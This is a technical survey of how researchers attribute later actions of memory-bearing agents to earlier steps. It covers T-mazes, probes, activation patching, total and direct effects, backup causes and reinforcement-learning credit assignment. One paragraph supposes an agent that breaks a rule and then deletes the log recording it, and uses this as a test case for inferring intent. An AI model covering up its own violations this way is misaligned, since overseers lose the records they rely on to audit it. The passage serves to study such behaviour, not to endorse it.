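# Attributing Causes Across Time in Stateful Agents and Long Rollouts

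## Agents with memory and the question of which earlier step mattered

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts in steps. At each step, it receives input from its surroundings and chooses an action, which affects the next input, until the task ends. Many agents keep information from one step to the next, so an action at step 200 may depend on input from step 3. Causal attribution across time means trying to find which earlier step or internal state caused a later action or outcome. Researchers study this in recurrent neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and in agents built on large language models, which write text, call tools such as a search engine, and read the results.

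The same terms describe both kinds of agent. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, takes an action a_t and gets a reward r_t, a number that measures how good the result is. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has received so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A rollout is one complete run. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, usually with later ones counting for less. It is written r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

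A language-model agent observes web pages or tool outputs and acts through clicks or commands. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also write out reasoning between observing and acting, in a cycle called ReAct (described in *ActKV*, 2026).

Memory matters because observations are usually incomplete. An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that bears on what happens next. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, put this as an inequality:

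Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, a_t) ≠ Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, a_t, …, o_0, a_0)

The whole past predicts the next observation and reward better than the present does. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) model language-model agents the same way, as systems that act on a history of observations and never see the underlying state directly.

### The T-maze

The standard toy example in this field comes from Bakker's 2001 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, which tested whether a recurrent network could use a piece of information long after seeing it. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a "road sign", either 011 or 110. Every later corridor cell looks like 101, and the T-junction at the far end looks like 010. At the junction, the agent must go north or south, as indicated by the sign. A correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one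 earns −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 cells, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a recurrent network with units designed to hold a value for a long time) succeeded in every run up to a length of 50.

Suppose the agent turns north at the junction and someone asks why. The observation at that moment doesn't indicate where the goal is, because it was 010 and would also have been 010 if the goal had been south. A policy that depends only on this observation turns north with some fixed probability p, so it is right with probability p when the goal is north and 1 − p when the goal is south. Since the two are equally likely, it is right half the time, whatever p is. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the maze in which the best memoryless policy has an expected return of 0.5, against 1.0 for a policy that recalls the cue.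 So an agent that keeps getting the turn right must be getting the cue from somewhere other than the junction.

Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the smallest number n such that, given the last n observations and actions, earlier ones make no difference to the policy's next action. In their maze, the best policy's memory length is the length of the entire rollout.

That still leaves open where the cue was stored in the meantime, and the agent's behaviour in the corridor doesn't show this, because it walks east whatever the cue was. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) quantifies this mismatch between memory and behaviour. With R possible cues, the agent has to carry log₂R bits through every cell of the corridor, but the correct action doesn't depend on the cue until the junction.

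### Three places where the past can sit

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. It computes the new state from the old state, the last action and the new observation, written h_t = u(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t). Anything the network itself remembers must pass through this state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) estimates how much information the hidden state carries about the agent's true position and goal in a T-maze with a corridor of length 50. There are 102 equally likely combinations of position and goal, so the maximum is log₂102, or about 6.67 bits. In networks that had learned the best policy, the estimate reached about 6.5 bits.

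Most language-model agents instead keep the text of earlier steps in the model's input, where the model can draw on any part of it at any step. To save time, the software that runs the model also stores internal activity it has already computed for each earlier piece of text, in the key-value cache. Ordinarily, the same text always produces the same cache, so the cache adds no information and it is safe to treat the text as the store.

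Deleting a passage from an agent's cache does not guarantee that its influence is gone, unless the experimenter recomputes everything that came after it. In *Cache Engineering for Agents*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents drop old cache entries while keeping the ones computed after them. Suppose an agent processes three passages, A, B and C. If it drops A after processing C, the entry for C was computed with A in view and can still carry information from it. If it drops A before processing C, the entry for C comes out different, although the agent retains passages B and C in both cases.

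Information about the past can also be stored outside the agent, in the world state, such as in files, databases or the positions of pieces on a board. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives an example. In its Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates the goal, the agent can see its own location, and the maze is wide enough for two separate paths. An agent that always takes one path after green and the other after purple can forget the signal after the first move, because its location now carries the same information. To check whether trained agents relied on this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Performance collapsed, because the agents had been using their location to store the signal and slipping changed it.

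Nobody has to design this in. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. One with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. (The path in that comparison was the shortest route to the goal, so it also showed the way, and it seems generous to count the whole gain as memory.)

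### What a state contains and what the agent uses

A natural first step is to check whether each memory store contains the cue, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. In the T-maze, one can train a probe on hidden states from the middle of the corridor to predict whether the sign was 011 or 110. If the probe is nearly always right, those hidden states contain the cue.

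But a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the hidden state, not that the agent uses it. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to the T-maze that drifted randomly and had no effect on reward. Training reduced the information the hidden state held about these irrelevant variables. With four of them, though, the hidden state still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the useful ones, largely because there was more to know about them.

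The same caution applies on a larger scale to language-model agents. Luo and colleagues had three models navigate a small grid with obstacles, and trained probes to pick out the best next move from the models' internal activity. In 34% to 58% of the states they evaluated, depending on the model, the probe found the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options without reliably acting on it. That seems plausible, though a probe trained on 1,200 maps may be computing part of the answer itself. Prompt text alone can also predict an agent's behavior well. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes predicted almost perfectly whether an agent was about to ask a question or act, but for one family of models a baseline that used only the prompt's content scored 0.93 to 0.99 on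 a scale where 1 is perfect.

Finding out what the agent uses requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one state, action or piece of history, with the rest of the system left to respond. In the T-maze, for example, an experimenter can flip the remembered sign halfway down the corridor and see which way the agent turns.

Intervening differs from observing correlations across many runs. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other, where opening the door gives a reward only if the agent has the key. A well-trained agent always collects the key first, so in its ordinary runs, being at the door predicts the reward perfectly. If the agent is instead placed at the door, the prediction is no longer reliable, because the agent may not have the key. The notation do(location = door) denotes this intervention.

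A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in one particular run if one thing had been different. In the T-maze, for example, the agent saw 011 and turned north, but it would have turned south if the sign had been 110. The usual way to test such a claim is to intervene on copies of the run.

Activation patching intervenes inside a network by copying internal activity from one run over the corresponding activity in another. In the T-maze, an experimenter could save the hidden state at cell 10 of a run that began with 110 and paste it in at cell 10 of a run that began with 011. If the turn reverses, that state was carrying the cue's effect. Patching often finds less causal influence than probes suggest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used it to test features that probes had linked to words the model would write later. The patched output was an exact match in under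 10% of cases and changed at all in under 30%.

A failed patch is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the cue may sit in more than one place. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent with both a recurrent state and a separate memory, trained on T-mazes where symbols along the corridor change what the cue means. On the hardest variant, probes could read the original cue from the recurrent state with 98% accuracy and from the separate memory with 85%. Going by the probes, the separate memory looks redundant. Yet cutting the policy off from it lowered the success rate by 0.28, and giving the policy *only* that memory left success at 0.26 or less. (Some of the damage may come from feeding the policy a kind of input it never met in training.)

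### When to intervene and how far ahead to look

The experimenter has to choose two settings for such a test, and changing either can reverse the result. The intervention time is the step at which the experimenter makes the change. The outcome horizon is the number of steps between that change and the measured behaviour.

For an agent that keeps the cue in its hidden state, the earlier patch at cell 10 of the 50-cell corridor has no effect on the next action, since the agent goes east with or without it. But the same patch has a total effect on the turn at the junction 40 steps later.

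Suau's experiments show that the effect of an intervention can depend on when it is made. In the Frozen T-Maze the agent's memory is a stack of past observations, so Suau could flip the signal bit in that stack at each cell and compare the action probabilities before and after. For an agent that had learned from raw estimates of future return, the flip mattered at the starting cell and hardly anywhere else. For an agent that had learned from advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state, it mattered throughout the maze. Whether the signal appears to cause the first agent's final turn therefore depends on when it is flipped. A flip at the start sends the agent down the other path, but a flip after it has left the starting cell has almost no effect, because by then the agent is relying on its location instead. This shift from memory to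 location during the rollout is one form of attribution drift.

How far ahead an effect is measured can matter just as much. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies a language model that mentions several candidate answers while it reasons. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the researchers swapped in its internal state from just before a mention of another. The next mention matched the swapped-in state 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The researchers call this result exploratory and note that the state just before a word is more or less bound to determine that word. Still, measuring only the next mention would make the swapped-in state look like a powerful cause, even though the swap had almost no measured effect on the final answer.

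Over longer horizons, the agent's surroundings also matter, because an altered action changes the history that later decisions depend on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes this about games between language-model agents. A test that changes one probability without replaying the rest of the game can therefore miss the larger consequence.

The right settings depend on the purpose of the analysis. To explain a single action, an investigator keeps that action fixed and searches backwards from it. An engineer debugging a failure takes the end of the run as the outcome and looks for a step worth fixing. It also helps to know what went wrong at that step, because an agent that never detected an obstacle needs a different repair from one that detected it and walked into it anyway.

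Training also depends on working out which earlier steps mattered, because a learning algorithm has to divide a late reward among earlier actions. This problem, called credit assignment, is separate from remembering. Ni and colleagues showed this by moving the sign one step to the left of the starting cell, so that the agent had to move there to see the cue. Agents built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had handled gaps of 1,500 steps when the cue was visible at the start. They failed at 250 steps when they had to learn that the first step left would lead to a reward much later.

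Suppose an agent breaks a rule and later deletes the log that recorded it. It may have planned forty steps earlier to hide the evidence, or it may have been following an instruction in the last tool output to tidy the folder. The deletion looks the same either way, so it doesn't reveal the agent's intent. One test is to remove the earlier plan, let the agent continue from there, and see whether it still deletes the log. If the log survives, that would not settle what the agent intended, but if the agent deletes the log just as often without the plan, the case for a cover-up is much weaker.

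## How timing, horizon and continuation define the effect

An experimenter who removes a plan from an agent's history and lets the agent continue still has several choices to make. They have to replace the plan with something, even if it is only a blank. They can look for the log one step later or at the end of the run. They can also let the agent act freely as it continues, or feed it the tool outputs from the original run.

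A precise definition makes these choices explicit. Let s_t be the thing that the experimenter changes at step t, x its original value and x′ its new one. Let Y_{t+k} be the outcome k steps later, and let c be the continuation, the rule by which the agent, the environment and any later interventions proceed after the change. The effect is a difference of two expectations, both taken from the same history up to step t:

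Effect(t, k, c) = E[Y_{t+k} | do(s_t = x′), c] − E[Y_{t+k} | do(s_t = x), c]

Economists study the same quantity and call its average an impulse response function. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) defines it for a "treatment" that someone assigns at each step. In the paper's continuation, later treatments follow the same rule as before, applied to the altered circumstances.

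Many other continuations are possible. With two options per step, a 20-step run has 2^20 possible treatment paths, or about a million, and the outcome could differ on every one. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, keep the earlier treatments as they happened and average over the later ones, with weights that the researcher chooses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) estimates effects 20 steps ahead while holding the changed variables at their new values throughout. Such a sustained intervention can succeed where a single change would wear off.

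### A memory that fades

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and reaches a junction at step 20, and its entire hidden state is one number, m. A cue for north sets m to +1 at step 0, and the agent multiplies m by 0.9 at each step. At the junction, it turns north if m is positive and south if m is negative. By then m has shrunk to 0.9^20, about 0.12. This is still positive, so the agent turns north.

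The derivative of the final memory with respect to the first is also 0.9^20, about 0.12, so a nudge of 0.01 at the start moves the final value by about 0.0012. The derivative is 0.35 for a nudge at step 10 and 0.9 at step 19. By this measure, early memories have little effect on the final one. Carlson and Shephard derive that, for linear systems in general, the effect after h steps is the initial change multiplied by the h-th power of a transition matrix.

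Yet flipping the sign of m at *any* step reverses the turn, because multiplying by 0.9 never changes a sign. By this measure every step matters equally. Subtracting 0.5 from m sends the agent south only from step 7 onwards, when m is below 0.5. At step 0 the subtraction leaves m at 0.5, and the agent still turns north.

All three results are correct. The derivative measures how the final number responds to a very small change, while the flip tests whether the remembered cue decides the turn. The flip is more useful for someone asking why the agent went north, and a derivative of 0.12 could mislead them badly.

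Setting m to zero would be different again, since zero has no sign and the turn would depend on how the agent breaks ties. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such changes to language model components on a single scale, where +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. Common ways of "removing" a component, such as setting it to zero or to its average, land at different points on this scale depending on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A reported effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

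### One run gives a table of effects

If we add a reminder at step 10 that resets m to +1, a flip before step 10 lasts only until the reset, and a flip after it lasts to the junction. The table shows how much a flip changes the sign of m at various later points, where −2 means the sign went from +1 to −1 and 0 means no change.

| Flip at step | 1 step later | 4 steps later | 8 steps later | At the junction |
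|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

No single number summarises this table, because an average would mostly reflect which steps and horizons the experimenter included. Even a single entry can hide variation between runs. If the reminder appeared in only half the runs, a flip at step 0 would have an expected effect of −1 at the junction, although each run would show either a full reversal or no effect.

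Filling in a large table takes a lot of compute, and predicting the missing entries gets harder as the horizon grows. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a network that takes an intervention time and a query time as inputs and predicts the effect. Most of its training queries have horizons of up to five steps, and according to the paper, accuracy will likely fall beyond that.

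### Total and direct effects

So far the flip has changed only the agent's memory. Now suppose a side passage at step 5 bypasses the reminder and rejoins the corridor further on, and the agent takes it whenever m is negative. A flip at step 3 sends the agent into the passage. The agent never sees the reminder, so m stays negative and it turns south at the junction. A flip at step 8 comes too late to change the route, so the agent still sees the reminder, which undoes the flip.

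In the table's last column, the flips at steps 0 and 3 now have an effect of −2, the flip at step 8 still has no effect, and the flip at step 12 still has an effect of −2. As the intervention moves later, the effect on the turn disappears and then returns. This pattern contradicts any simple rule that recent steps matter more.

The total effect of flipping m at step 3 is −2, because it includes the new route and everything else that follows from the flip. An experimenter could instead make the same flip but replay the original observations, including the reminder. The turn would then stay north, so the direct effect, the part that remains when the route is held fixed, is 0.

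Carlson and Shephard draw the same distinction between the total effect, which lets later treatments respond to the change, and the direct effect, which holds them at their actual values. The related blip effect sets later treatments to a fixed reference. When the outcome comes at the same step as the change, the total and direct effects are equal because nothing has had time to respond. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) gives an economic example of the indirect part, in which a shock also changes the economy's regime in the next period.

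The total effect is the right measure for predicting what would have happened in the run. The direct effect is better for finding out whether the network itself still carries the old value. Some experiments measure neither effect cleanly, such as those that edit an agent's history but leave its files unchanged.

The memory and the route interact, so the total effect here can't be split into a sum of one part from each. Flipping the memory while keeping the original route has an effect of 0, because the reminder repairs the memory. Pushing the agent into the side passage with its memory intact also has an effect of 0, because m is still positive at the junction. Doing both reverses the turn, which is an effect of −2.

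### Backup causes

The separate effects don't add up to the combined effect because the early memory and the reminder are each enough to make the agent turn north. An investigator who removed them one at a time would see the agent still turn north and conclude that neither mattered.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In the case called overdetermination, both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by the simplest counterfactual test neither rock broke it. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

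Researchers have measured something like preemption in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between words, help write the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

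Gong and colleagues also prove that when components of the intact model are examined one at a time, a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for other heads whose removal starts to matter. Ranking heads this way placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

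Researchers disagree about whether such backups switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components always oppose the main one, in proportion to its signal, so removing the main one only ends that opposition. They fitted straight lines to the responses at three doses, and the lines predicted responses at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is decent evidence against a sudden switch in the cases they tested, though it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. On either account, removing one component at a time understates what it does.

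These experiments concern components within a single prediction. An agent can also keep spare copies outside the network, in its notes and files. Testing pairs of causes helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Mueller suggests also inserting a suspected cause where it was absent, since this can reveal the effect of a cause that is sufficient by itself.

Mueller warns against a second shortcut, multiplying effects along a chain of steps. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder doesn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a coding agent's mistake may prompt it to run a test, and the test may lead it to fix the mistake. Each step causes the next, but the finished program is the same as if the mistake had never happened.

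### The earliest fix and the last chance

When people ask where a failed run went wrong, they may mean either of two steps. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The point of no return is the step at which recovery stops being possible.

Suppose the goal is north but the agent misreads the cue and starts with m = −1, and that a negative memory now leads it into the side passage only nine times in ten. Its chance of success is 1 before the misreading and 0.1 afterwards, since it recovers only if it stays in the main corridor and sees the reminder. The chance falls to 0 once it enters the side passage. The decisive step is therefore the misreading at step 0, and the point of no return is the entry into the side passage at step 5.

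That answer assumes nobody helps the agent. If an outside monitor could flip the agent's memory, recovery would remain possible until the turn at step 20. So the point of no return also depends on the continuation, and anyone who claims that a run was "already lost" should specify who or what was allowed to intervene.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted 47 failed agent runs from many points to estimate the chance of success from each, then compared these estimates with the steps that language-model judges blamed. Of the judges' 162 labels, 43 fell after the point of no return, when no correction to the agent's behaviour could have saved the run.

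### Three kinds of attribution drift

In the corridor without a side passage, the cue stays in one number until the reminder overwrites it. Real agents are more complicated, and an attribution that holds at step 5 may fail at step 15 for any of three reasons.

The information may move within the hidden state. For example, a memory made of two numbers might store the cue as (1, 0) and rotate the pair by 10 degrees at each step. After nine steps, the memory is (0, 1). An experimenter who still edits the first number will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that the agent has forgotten the cue, which is now stored in the second number. Experiments on recurrent networks can measure this kind of movement, and experimenters can avoid this mistake by finding the relevant direction again at each step.

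The information may also leave the hidden state and enter text or the world. The side passage moves it into the agent's position, as the two paths did in the Frozen T-Maze. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this affects debugging. In 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents, the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. Knowing which step or agent was at fault is useful, but a repair also requires knowing which part of the agent's state carried the error from its origin to its symptoms. If a bad assumption has ended up in a configuration file, for example, correcting the agent's notes won't help.

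Finally, changing only the horizon can change the ranking of causes. Suppose two memories influence an action, one starting at 4 and keeping 0.7 of its value per step, the other starting at 1 and keeping 0.9. After five steps the first is still larger, at 0.67 against 0.59, but after six the second is larger, at 0.53 against 0.47. An experimenter who measures at step 5 and one who measures at step 6 will correctly name different main causes.

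### Unrolling the agent and its world

In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate part of the effect table from logged runs. They start with a diagram of the causal links among the features of the state and the action. For each of these variables, they use the logs to learn a function that predicts it from its direct causes. They then link copies of this model, one per time step, change a variable in an early copy, and calculate the effect on the last action.

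To explain one particular run, they also have to recover the noise in that run. They assume each variable equals its learned function plus noise, so they subtract the function's prediction from the observed value to get the noise. They keep that noise the same when they recalculate the run with the change.

They define a variable's importance as the size of the change in the action divided by the size of the perturbation, δ, that caused it. When there are only a few possible actions, a small perturbation often leaves the action unchanged, so the importance is zero. They therefore offer a second version based on the Q-value, the expected return from taking an action and following the policy afterwards.

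Wang and colleagues tested importance over time in a game of Blackjack. The agent sees its hand total, the dealer's card and whether it holds a usable ace, then decides whether to draw or stick. They used the Q-value version to measure how much earlier steps mattered for the last decision. The importance of the hand and of the dealer's card was flat over time, while the importance of past actions rose towards the end.

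The flat line makes sense because a hand is a running total. One extra point early in the game is usually still one extra point at the end, as if the fading memory kept all of its value instead of 0.9 of it. This agent has no memory of its own, so the test shows only influence that passes through the world, here the cards on the table. The result is more an illustration from one game than a general finding about old actions.

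The choice between the two measures also matters. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, where a is the action. The best action depends only on S₁, but S₂ has far more influence on the reward. The Q-value measure therefore ranks S₂ first, even though S₂ doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

The method needs a correct diagram, additive noise and causal relations that stay the same at every step. The results also depend on the perturbation size δ. In a test with a car that must brake before an obstacle, larger perturbations spread the importance over more steps and lowered its peak. Additive noise suits a running total of cards reasonably well, but its meaning is much less clear for a language model's sentences. Wang and colleagues also note that their models may struggle with inputs as complex as images.

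### Splitting the effect of one action

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) examine how a single action's effect reached the outcome. Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. Each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, which a clinician can override. In one failed run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the estimated chance of success would have been 82%. Since the actual run failed, the total effect is 0.82.

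Some of that effect comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and some from how the treatment would have changed the patient's condition. To isolate the first part, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the original treatment at step 10 but replace all later actions with those that would have followed the alternative. This hybrid run has an estimated success chance of 0.374. Going from the hybrid run to the full alternative, by changing the treatment as well, adds the remaining 0.446. In symbols:

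total effect = (hybrid − actual) + (alternative − hybrid) = 0.374 + 0.446 = 0.82

The hybrid term cancels, so the two parts always add up. They would not always add up if both were measured from the actual run, as the corridor example shows. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same failure when they measured both parts this way in a grid world where robots deliver coloured objects.

However, this solution's division of the effect depends on which hybrid it uses. In the corridor, a hybrid with the new route and the old memory assigns the entire −2 to the memory, while one with the old route and the new memory assigns it all to the route. In the sepsis case, the 54% of the effect assigned to the patient's condition likewise includes anything that required both the new treatment and the new responses. The method behind these percentages is consistent, but another consistent method could divide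 the effect differently.

How the effect splits between the agents and the environment also depends on where one intervenes. In the grid world, a language model tells the robots what to do. Forcing a robot to pick up a green object had the same total effect as forcing the language model to order the pickup. Part of the effect of forcing the robot ran through the environment, but the effect of forcing the language model ran entirely through the agents, because the language model can't move anything itself.

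Dividing the agents' part of the effect between the clinician and the AI raises the same problem of combined effects. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis runs, the two agents' separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages each agent's added effect over every order in which the agents could be included.

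All of these figures depend on what would have happened to the same patient with the same luck, which ordinary data can't show. Suppose two treatments each save half of all patients. They might save the same half or opposite halves. The chance that a patient who died under the first treatment would have survived under the second is 0 if they save the same half and 1 if they save opposite halves, but the survival rates are the same either way.

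Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the noise at each point is independent and that, given an ordering of the possible outcomes, a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. In the two-treatment example, ranking survival above death under both treatments implies that the treatments save the same half. They repeated the sepsis experiments with five other random orderings and found similar average patterns, which is reassuring about the choice of ordering but doesn't test the assumption itself. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, their estimates were accurate to within the standard error. They had no such check for the sepsis patient, so the 82% depends on the assumption being right.

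## Estimating from rewards which earlier actions deserve credit

The sepsis estimate was about one patient, so it needed an assumption about that patient's luck. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't need one, because it averages over many rollouts. If an agent tries an action and its alternatives often enough in the same situation, the difference in average later reward measures what that action contributes. Working out what each action contributes is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit matters because with unlimited experience, plain averaging would usually be enough.

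### The advantage of an action

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from that state. The Q-value from the Blackjack test, Q(s, a), is the same except that it fixes the first action as a. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent at a fork goes left half the time. It succeeds in 80% of runs after going left and 20% after going right. The value of the fork is 0.5, so going left has an advantage of +0.3 and going right has an advantage of −0.3. A policy gradient algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

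The advantage is a total effect in the earlier sense. The intervention is the choice of action at step t, the outcome is everything the agent earns from then on, and the continuation is the agent's own policy. Unusually, the action is compared with whatever the policy normally does. Once the agent has learned to go left every time, the value of the fork rises to 0.8 and the advantage of going left drops to 0, although a right turn would still make most runs fail. An advantage of 0 is sensible for training, because there is nothing left to improve, but it would be a misleading answer to the question of why the run succeeded.

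### Why delay makes credit hard to estimate

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 200 steps away is multiplied by 0.99^200, or about 0.13. An action at the start that decides the outcome therefore gets about 0.13 of the credit that an equally decisive action at the end gets. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, objects that when every action in a sequence is necessary for the result, each should get equal credit.

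Temporal-difference learning updates value estimates without waiting for the end of the run. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α(r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t))

Here α sets the size of the update, and the part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, δ_t. Suppose the agent passes through the same 200 states in every run, gets a reward only at the end, and begins with every estimate at zero. In the first run, only the last state's estimate changes. In the second run, the estimate for the state before it changes too. The starting state's estimate doesn't change until run 200.

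Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state has a trace, a number that rises when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Every error then updates all the states in proportion to their traces, so the final reward affects the starting state's estimate in the very first run, though only faintly. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state that the agent visited 50 steps earlier gets about 0.3% of the update. The same weighting appears in the usual estimate of the advantage, which Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, take as their starting point:

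Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Raising λ from near 0 to near 1 makes the result depend less on value estimates, which may be wrong, and more on the rewards the agent received, which are noisy.

The noise grows with the delay between action and reward, because the return from an early step includes every later reward, even those the action didn't affect. Suppose an action adds 1 to a reward 200 steps later, and each step in between yields an unrelated random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 200, so the return has a standard deviation of about 14. The agent then needs about 200 runs before the standard error of its average is as small as the effect, and twice as many if the delay doubles. Discounting at 0.99 makes nearby effects easier to detect but this distant one much harder. It halves the noise, to a standard deviation of about 7, but shrinks the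 effect to 0.13, so the number of runs needed rises to about 2,750.

### Reasoning back from the outcome

All these methods use time as a stand-in for relevance, as Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. They propose to start from the outcome instead and estimate how much more likely it makes the earlier action look. For an action a in state s and a later state y, the ratio is

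h(a | s, y) / π(a | s)

The numerator is the probability that the agent took the action, given that it later reached y. The denominator is the probability that the policy would take the action.

Suppose the agent goes left at the fork half the time, but 90% of the runs that later reach a treasure room began by going left. The ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for right. An action's advantage is the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by its ratio minus 1. Ignoring discounting, a treasure worth 10 adds 8 to left's total and subtracts 8 from right's. A reward that the agent collects equally often either way has a ratio of 1, so it adds neither value nor noise to the estimates. A single run also updates the estimates for both actions, including the one the agent didn't take.

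By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of reaching y after action a, divided by the probability of reaching y under the policy as a whole. The ratio is a causal quantity as long as s includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the agent chose using a memory that s leaves out, the ratio may partly reflect that memory's contents.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the hindsight method on a task called Delayed Effect. The first action decides whether the run ends in a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same whichever action the agent took. An algorithm that relied on value estimates for those states could not learn the task. Waiting for the full return worked until the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards, and the hindsight method performed best as the noise increased. A variant that conditions on the total return instead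 of a later state did no better than the ordinary policy gradient, because the total included the noise.

The ratio is harder to learn if it also depends on how many steps the agent took to reach y, so Harutyunyan and colleagues use one ratio for reaching y at any later time. Schubert reports a problem with this on Shortcut, another of their tasks, where the agent moves along a chain of states and receives a penalty at every step. From each state it can jump straight to the goal or move to the next state in the chain. Both actions eventually lead to the goal, so a ratio that ignores time hardly distinguishes them. The algorithm discounts rewards by their delay, but it uses the delay from the run that happened, so after a slow run it applies the long delay even to the jump, which would have been quick.

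Schubert's fix is to train the hindsight estimate with more weight on cases in which the agent reached the later state quickly. The original definition includes a probability of "survival" at each step, so the weighting arguably restores something the simpler training had left out. The weighted version learned faster than the unweighted one. It performed as well as the ordinary policy gradient on the original version of Shortcut, but couldn't beat it on a harder version.

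The ratio also depends on the policy, and Schubert's main finding is that it is hard to keep the estimate accurate as the policy changes during training. Agents trained with the exact ratio could clearly outperform those trained with the ordinary policy gradient, which suggests that the idea is sound and the problem is estimating the ratio.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the actual outcome into the language model's prompt and reads off the probability the model then assigns to each action, instead of training a separate estimator. This takes much less compute than counting runs, but the numerator becomes the model's estimate of what led to the outcome, which could be wrong.

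### Redistributing reward and separating skill from luck

Another approach is to move the reward to earlier steps. In RUDDER, a method Schubert reviews, a network learns to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions. The algorithm then works out how much each step contributed to the prediction and distributes the return accordingly. For example, if the predicted return rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the agent picks up a key, that step might receive 0.7 immediately. With a perfect redistribution, no reward would be delayed. But a prediction can also rise because of luck, and the agent would then be rewarded for it.

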